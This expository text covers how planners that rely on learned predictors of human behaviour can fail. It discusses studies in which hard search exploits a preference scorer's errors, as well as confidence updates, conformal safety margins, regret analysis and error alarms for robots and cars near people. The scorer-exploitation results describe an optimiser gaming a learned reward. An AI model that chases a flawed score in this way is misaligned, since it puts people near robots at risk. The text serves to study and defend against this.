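Developers usually test a model that predicts human behaviour on recordings they held back from its training. A good result means the model is often right in situations like the recorded ones. But a planner uses the model to score actions that may be missing from the recordings, and picks the actions that score best. Two studies from late 2026 measured how badly a planner can perform when its model passes ordinary tests. One used predictions of human judgements rather than actions, and the other involved no people, but a model of human behaviour could cause the same planning mistakes.

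### Why a good test score can mislead

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, had simulated robots plan with a *scorer*, a small neural network trained to predict which of two clips of a robot a person would prefer. At each step the planner drafted 256 short plans, all variations on what a behaviour-cloned controller would do. It then averaged them, giving plan *i* the weight

wᵢ ∝ exp(Ĵᵢ / λ)

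where Ĵᵢ is the plan's predicted score. With a large λ all the plans count about equally. With a small λ, which Bakshi and Bose call hard search, nearly all the weight goes to the plan with the highest predicted score. Because the robots were simulated, the true score of each run was also known.

| Task | Labels used to train the scorer | True score, gentle search | True score, hard search | Hard search with a perfect scorer |
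|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 2,000 from crowd workers | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping (Hopper) | 2,000 from crowd workers | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Sliding a plate | 500 synthetic | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |
| Opening a drawer | 500 synthetic | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer | 300 from one person | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |

Harder search lowered the true score in every row. In the hopping task it did so even with a perfect scorer, because the planner planned only 20 steps ahead and the robot fell over after that. Scorer errors were therefore not the only cause of the drop in that task.

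The scorer with 300 human labels was the most accurate on held-back labels, at 97%. Yet with this scorer, the robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search and in none with hard search, though the cloned controller on its own had opened it every time.

The person who labelled the clips could not choose between the two clips in 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. With only the other 245 pairs, also in their true order, it never opened the drawer. Dropping 55 random pairs instead did not cause this failure. The planner was choosing among 256 similar plans, so it depended on the close comparisons that the person could not make. In the failed runs, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

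Opening a window was the exception, because search helped with every number of labels, raising the score from 295 to between 375 and 392. Random variations on the controller's plan did less harm in that task, and the scorer was good enough at picking the better ones.

Results on held-back labels did not show which tasks would go wrong. The drawer scorer trained on 500 labels was 88% accurate on held-back labels, but its scores for the planner's own options had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true scores. The hopping scorer's correlation was only 0.08 on recorded data but 0.66 on the planner's options.

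An average error also doesn't show which predictions are wrong. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested a program that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The program's model predicted 12 numbers, of which six mattered to the task, such as the program's position, and six did not, such as the position of a wandering object. Two versions of the model had nearly the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The program reached the goal 97% of the time with the first version, whose added errors were all in irrelevant numbers, and 37% of the time with the second. In traffic, a predictor could likewise be accurate about most cars but wrong about the one driver whose response determines whether a merge is safe.

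Counting only the relevant errors was a much better guide for models with artificial errors, but not for the seven that had learned from data. One learned model had the smallest relevant error of all, yet the planner using it reached the goal only 4% of the time. Another had learned from random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. It did not predict that walking onto the key would pick it up, so the planner never predicted getting through the door. A rare event adds little to an average error, even when the plan depends on it. Drivers who refuse to yield may be just as rare in traffic recordings.

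### Testing the predictor on the planner's own options

Bakshi and Bose also worked out how hard a planner can safely search. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the 256 plans, and let *s* measure how unevenly the planner weights them. Then

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σ × s

where both gains are relative to giving every plan the same weight. If the planner averages the best *k* of N plans, s = √(N/k − 1). Choosing the single best of 256 gives s = 16, and averaging the best 64 gives s = 1.7.

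Suppose σ is 0.5, the top plan has a predicted gain of 2.8, and the best 64 have an average predicted gain of 1.3. Choosing the top plan guarantees only a gain of 2.8 − 0.5 × 16 = −5.2, so it could do serious harm. Averaging the best 64 guarantees a gain of about 0.4. These guarantees assume the worst case, in which the errors inflate the predicted gains of the plans that the planner prefers. Random errors do less damage, as in the earlier calculation of the optimiser's curse.

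To estimate σ, somebody ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own options. If the scorer agrees with a share *c* of these rankings, its estimated correlation with the true scores is

ρ = sin(π(c − ½))

Agreement of 75% gives a correlation of 0.71. At 50% agreement the correlation is zero, so the planner stops searching and weights all plans equally.

When the rankings came from true scores, this rule led to the drawer and plate tasks being completed in every run and kept 86–94% of the cloned controller's score. With the scorer trained on 300 human labels, the rule always prevented a search, and the drawer opened every time.

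A real robot has no access to true scores, so a person would have to rank the pairs. When the person who had trained the scorer also did the ranking, the rule gave the scorer too much weight and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With another person's rankings, it opened in all 10. A check can miss any mistake that the checker shares with the predictor. Comparing several scorers trained on the same labels has this weakness too, and their disagreement understated the true errors by a factor of up to 2.8. Testing an assistant with a second simulated user has the same weakness.

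Taking half of the 500 drawer labels from the planner's own runs helped most, raising the score under hard search from 504 to 834. The equivalent for a driving predictor would be to record how people respond while the planner is in control, which is slower and may put them at risk.

### Losing confidence when people do something unlikely

A system can also watch for errors while it is running. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) did this for a small drone flying near a person on foot. Their predictor was the noisy-rational model from the first section, not a foundation model. In that model, a large rationality coefficient θ means the person almost always takes the best route to a goal. Fisac and colleagues treat θ as a measure of how well the model is working. If the person keeps doing things to which the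 model assigns a low probability, they may have a good reason that the model doesn't include.

The drone keeps a probability b(θ) for each of about ten values of θ. After the person takes action *h* in situation *s*, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) = b(θ) × p(h | s, θ) / Σ b(θ′) × p(h | s, θ′)

The sum runs over all the values θ′ that the drone considers. Take an example with only two values and three possible steps:

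| | Straight on | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence, θ = 2.9 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Low confidence, θ = 0.29 | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The drone starts out 90% sure of the high value, so it gives a step to the left a probability of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. The person then steps left. The probability of the high value becomes

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30) = 60%

After a second step to the left it is 20%, and the drone gives a third such step a probability of 25%. The drone has spread its forecast over more of the room without learning why the person is going left. Because it rejects any point on its path where the chance of a collision is above 1%, it now avoids a larger area. If the person starts to behave as predicted again, confidence recovers and the area shrinks.

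Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. In one test, people walked round a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model. The drone that updated its confidence in the model almost always kept a safe distance. It also reached its goal sooner than drones with a fixed high or low confidence, which came closer to the person. In another test, people walked to a place that was not on the drone's list of goals. All three versions kept similar distances, but the updating one was several seconds faster. When the model predicted people's movements accurately, updating made little difference.

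The people in these tests could not react to the simulated drone, and the method assumes they would not. The 1% limit applies to each moment separately, so the chance of a collision somewhere along the path can be higher. Fisac and colleagues rely on frequent replanning to make up for this.

The same idea works with learned predictors. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies it to Trajectron++, a small learned model, to predict how a human-driven car will move. The method leaves the forecast unchanged when confidence is high, and widens the range of steering and acceleration that the other driver might use when confidence is low. Preparing for every physically possible move at all times would be safer, but the paper calls this overly conservative. The update also has to be fast enough to keep up with the person, and *Fast Confidence-Aware Human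 Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses hardware acceleration for this.

### Safety margins from past errors

A confidence update depends on a model of how people behave when the predictor is wrong. *Conformal prediction* avoids this by using only a record of past errors. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, applied it to robots and cars moving among pedestrians. They collected *n* errors, each the distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual positions. For a permitted miss rate δ, the margin is the *k*-th smallest error, where

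k = (n + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

With 99 errors and a miss rate of 5%, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.2 metres, the planner allows for the pedestrian being anywhere within 1.2 metres of the predicted position.

If the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked by size with the 99 earlier ones, it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95. The method requires the errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It works with any predictor, though the margin will be wide if the predictor is poor.

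A plan that lasts several steps needs more data. To keep the miss rate at 5% over 20 steps, Lindemann and colleagues divide the 5% by 20, which leaves 0.25% for each step. With only 99 errors, the threshold would have to be the hundredth smallest error, which does not exist. At least 399 errors are needed.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method with a recurrent network as the predictor, not a foundation model. In one simulation, 498 of 500 test cases stayed within the margins, although the method guaranteed only 95%. In another, a simulated car crossed a junction with four pedestrians and came too close to them in 1 of 100 runs. Dividing the miss rate among the steps makes the margins wider than necessary, so some of this safety required less direct routes.

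The guaranteed rate is also an average over everybody. If 5% of pedestrians are running and the rest are walking, a margin that is always wide enough for walkers and never wide enough for runners still meets the 5% target. It would not protect the people who differ most from the typical pedestrian, and a homogenised model already predicts those people badly.

Errors often change during use, for example when a crowd becomes busier. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, adjust the margin after every step. The planner keeps a working miss rate δₜ and updates it by

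δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

where eₜ is 1 if the last error was larger than the margin and 0 if not, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. Let δ and γ both be 0.05. A single miss cuts the working rate from 5% to 0.25%, which makes the next margin about as wide as the largest recent error. Each step without a miss adds 0.25 percentage points, so it takes 19 of them to get back to 5%.

This method does not need exchangeable errors, but its guarantee is weaker. With these numbers, the average miss rate over 100 steps is at most 7%. The seven misses this allows could all come within a few seconds, while someone is crossing in front of the robot. The guarantee also covers only predictions one step ahead.

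In the test, a simulated drone had to dodge a thrown frisbee, which, unlike a person, did not react to the drone. With a 5% miss rate, the drone never hit the frisbee when it had a plan, but in 19% of 1,000 simulations the planner found no plan that respected the margins. Two other methods failed to find one in 2% and 10% of simulations. Dixit and colleagues attribute the planner's 19% failure rate to sudden jumps in the margin.

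### When a new plan changes how people respond

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's movements do not affect the pedestrians. They consider this roughly true of a car that drives conservatively, but the assumption fails when a car relies on other people making room.

Suppose engineers collect 99 prediction errors while a car approaches a crossing slowly. The 95th smallest is 1.0 metre and the 80th smallest is 0.6 metres. With a margin of 1.0 metre, the planner makes the car approach faster. Pedestrians now hesitate or step back, which adds 0.4 metres to every error. Any error that would have been above 0.6 metres is now above 1.0, so the miss rate is 20% instead of 5%. The old and new errors are not exchangeable. Measuring again at the higher speed would give a wider margin, so the planner would slow the car down and people's behaviour would change again.

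Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, address this circular dependence in simulation before the robot moves. The robot makes a plan, a simulated crowd reacts to it, and the errors in that simulation set the margins for the next plan. This repeats until the plan and the margins stop changing or the process reaches a limit on the number of rounds. If the plan is still changing at the limit, the robot carries out a plan using margins calculated for the previous one. The guarantee also depends on the simulated crowd. Huang and colleagues use a standard program in which everyone heads for a goal while avoiding collisions, so the margins can be wrong if real people hesitate or refuse to give way.

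Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, instead put a limit on how much people can react. They assume that

largest change in a person's position ≤ β × largest change in the car's controls

for a known number β. The car starts with a very cautious plan and repeats it several times while recording people's movements. For the next plan, it uses the margin from those recordings plus an allowance for the change in its own behaviour. Suppose the measured margin is 0.8 metres, β is 0.5 metres for each m/s² of acceleration, and the new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.4 m/s². The allowance is 0.2 metres and the new margin is 1.0 metre.

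This method's guarantee holds in every round, not just on average over the long run, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues believe it is the first valid one for settings where people react. It requires a trustworthy value of β, which may be hard to find. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross does not respond in proportion to the car's speed. If the car approaches slightly more slowly, a person who would have waited at the kerb can instead be several metres out in the road. A β large enough to cover such a jump could make the car as cautious as if it had no predictor. They tested the method in simulation, on a car and pedestrian and on a drone.

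### Finding the mispredictions that mattered

Many wrong predictions have no effect on what a robot does. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, look through records of past runs for the errors that led to a worse decision. They measure *regret*, which compares what the robot did with what it would have done if it had known how people were going to behave:

regret = max over a of P(a | what people did) − P(action taken | what people did)

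P is the probability that the robot's own planner would give each action if it knew what people actually did. Regret is 0 if the robot chose the best action despite the wrong prediction, and close to 1 if its choice was very poor in hindsight. A wrong prediction about a distant car that was never in the way produces no regret.

They tried this on 96 simulated driving scenes of 20 seconds each. The predictor had 17.7 million parameters and was not a foundation model. Of the 20 scenes with the largest ordinary prediction errors, only about a third were also among the 20 with the most regret. A rival method flagged a scene whenever the car did much worse than it had predicted, and it flagged all 96. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the simulated drivers were so unlike the real ones in the training data that every result came as a surprise. An alarm that goes off every time is no use for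 finding the serious cases. (The regret method flagged 20 scenes because the researchers had set that number, so these figures are not detection rates.)

Retraining the predictor on the 20 highest-regret scenes of the 76 available cut the collision penalty in similar new scenes from 10.8 to 3.8. Retraining on 20 random scenes cut it to 7.2, and on all 76 to 1.2. Regret seems a good way to choose cases when engineers have time to study only a few, although only three of the new scenes were high-regret.

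Nakamura and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot near a real pedestrian. Regret was 0.31 when a wrong prediction brought the two unexpectedly close, and 0.05 when a wrong prediction made no difference.

The regret calculation holds people's behaviour fixed, which is a serious weakness for a planner that influences people. For example, a car might wait to turn left while an oncoming driver goes past. Given that the driver kept going, waiting was the right choice, and regret is zero. But the driver might have yielded if the car had edged forward, so a car that is always too cautious could still have near-zero regret almost every time.

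### How soon an alarm can come

Regret can be measured only after the event. A *change-point detector* is used while the predictor is running, to find when its errors start to follow a new pattern. The detector has to balance false alarms against delay in detecting a change.

A simple detector that raises an alarm after a certain number of forecast errors in a row exceed the margin shows the trade-off. Suppose a car checks its forecasts twice a second, and 5% of errors exceed the margin in normal conditions. Then conditions change, perhaps because a football match has just ended and the streets are crowded, and half of the errors exceed it.

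| Misses in a row needed for an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 3.5 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Three | 70 minutes | 7 seconds |

Requiring a third miss makes false alarms 20 times rarer but more than doubles the delay. At 45 mph, a car covers about 60 metres in three seconds and 140 in seven. Better detectors, such as the cumulative-sum test, add up evidence from every error instead of waiting for an unbroken run, but reducing their false alarms still slows detection. The figures above depend on misses being independent. But someone who leaves the predicted path will usually still be off it half a second later, so one harmless detour could set off the alarm.

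This kind of detector suits lasting changes. It would not have helped Google's car in Mountain View, where one wrong prediction about a bus led to a collision.

### What each method can detect

| Method | When it helps | What it can detect or cover | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-back recordings | Before use | Poor prediction in familiar situations | Errors about the actions the planner prefers |
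| Ranking the planner's own options | Before use | Predictor exploitation | Mistakes that the person ranking them shares |
| Run-time confidence | After a few surprising actions | A person who does not fit the model | Errors about actions the system has not tried |
| Conformal margin | At every step | Errors of the usual size | Changes in behaviour, including those the plan causes |
| Change-point detector | After several large errors | A lasting distribution shift | A single sudden error |
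| Regret | After the event | Errors that led to a worse decision | How people would have responded to another action |

None of these methods reliably detects when a planner treats a correlation as an effect of its own actions. To check this, someone has to try the action, preferably first at low speed or on a test track. The methods also show little about differences between people unless developers calculate errors separately for groups such as cyclists, children and people using wheelchairs.

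All the tests described here concern movement, where a system can compare predicted and actual positions several times a second. A conversational system could do the same only if it forecasts something it will later observe. Cicero predicted the other players' moves in each turn of Diplomacy and saw their actual moves minutes later, so it could have kept a record of its errors for each player. The reward model in the political experiments had learned to predict participants' next messages, so a run of messages it rated unlikely could have served as a warning.

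An assistant trained on simulated users makes no forecast when it talks to a real person, but its developers could run the simulator alongside it and measure how low a probability the simulator assigns to the person's messages. Exact wording would be a poor basis for this measure, because people can refuse an offer in countless ways and a language model gives each of them a low probability. Sorting replies into a few kinds, such as accepting, refusing and asking a question, would be closer to comparing a road user's predicted and actual positions.

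### After an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the system can switch to a better action. The mildest response is to slow down or keep further away, as the drone does when confidence in its forecast falls. This gives the system more time to observe the person, but it can bring back the freezing robot problem.

A system that finds no acceptable plan still has to act. Dixit and colleagues leave backup controllers for such cases to future work. Lindemann and colleagues, in their test with the simulated car, let the planner break the safety margin, with a penalty, when it could not otherwise find a plan. This keeps the car moving, but the guarantee does not apply while the margin is broken.

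Asking often takes little effort when the person can answer. The robot that passed dirty utensils could have asked who should take the knife instead of relying on a prediction of trust. A car at a junction can do much the same by edging forward, if there is time.

The system can also stop optimising and fall back on a simpler policy. This worked very well in the drawer task because the cloned controller was already good. In the running task, the fallback scored only 412, when good planning could have reached 980. The most heavily optimised bargaining software would have done about as well with people using plain imitation.

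An alarm's value depends on how often it is wrong. In the merging example, merging scores 10 if the driver behind makes room and −100 if not, and waiting scores 2. If the car plans 10,000 merges and wrongly predicts that the driver will make room in 100 of them, a monitor that catches 90 of these errors in time saves 102 points on each, or 9,180 in total. If the monitor also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 9,900 merges, the car waits needlessly 495 times and loses 8 points each time, or 3,960 in total. The monitor is well worth using, even though fewer than one in six of its alarms is justified.

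If the false-alarm rate were 15%, the car would lose 11,880 points to needless waiting and would do better without the monitor. The calculation treats waiting as safe, which it may not be once the car has started to move across. A car that brakes mid-merge because of a false alarm depends on the driver behind reacting in time, and its predictor may be no better at forecasting that reaction.
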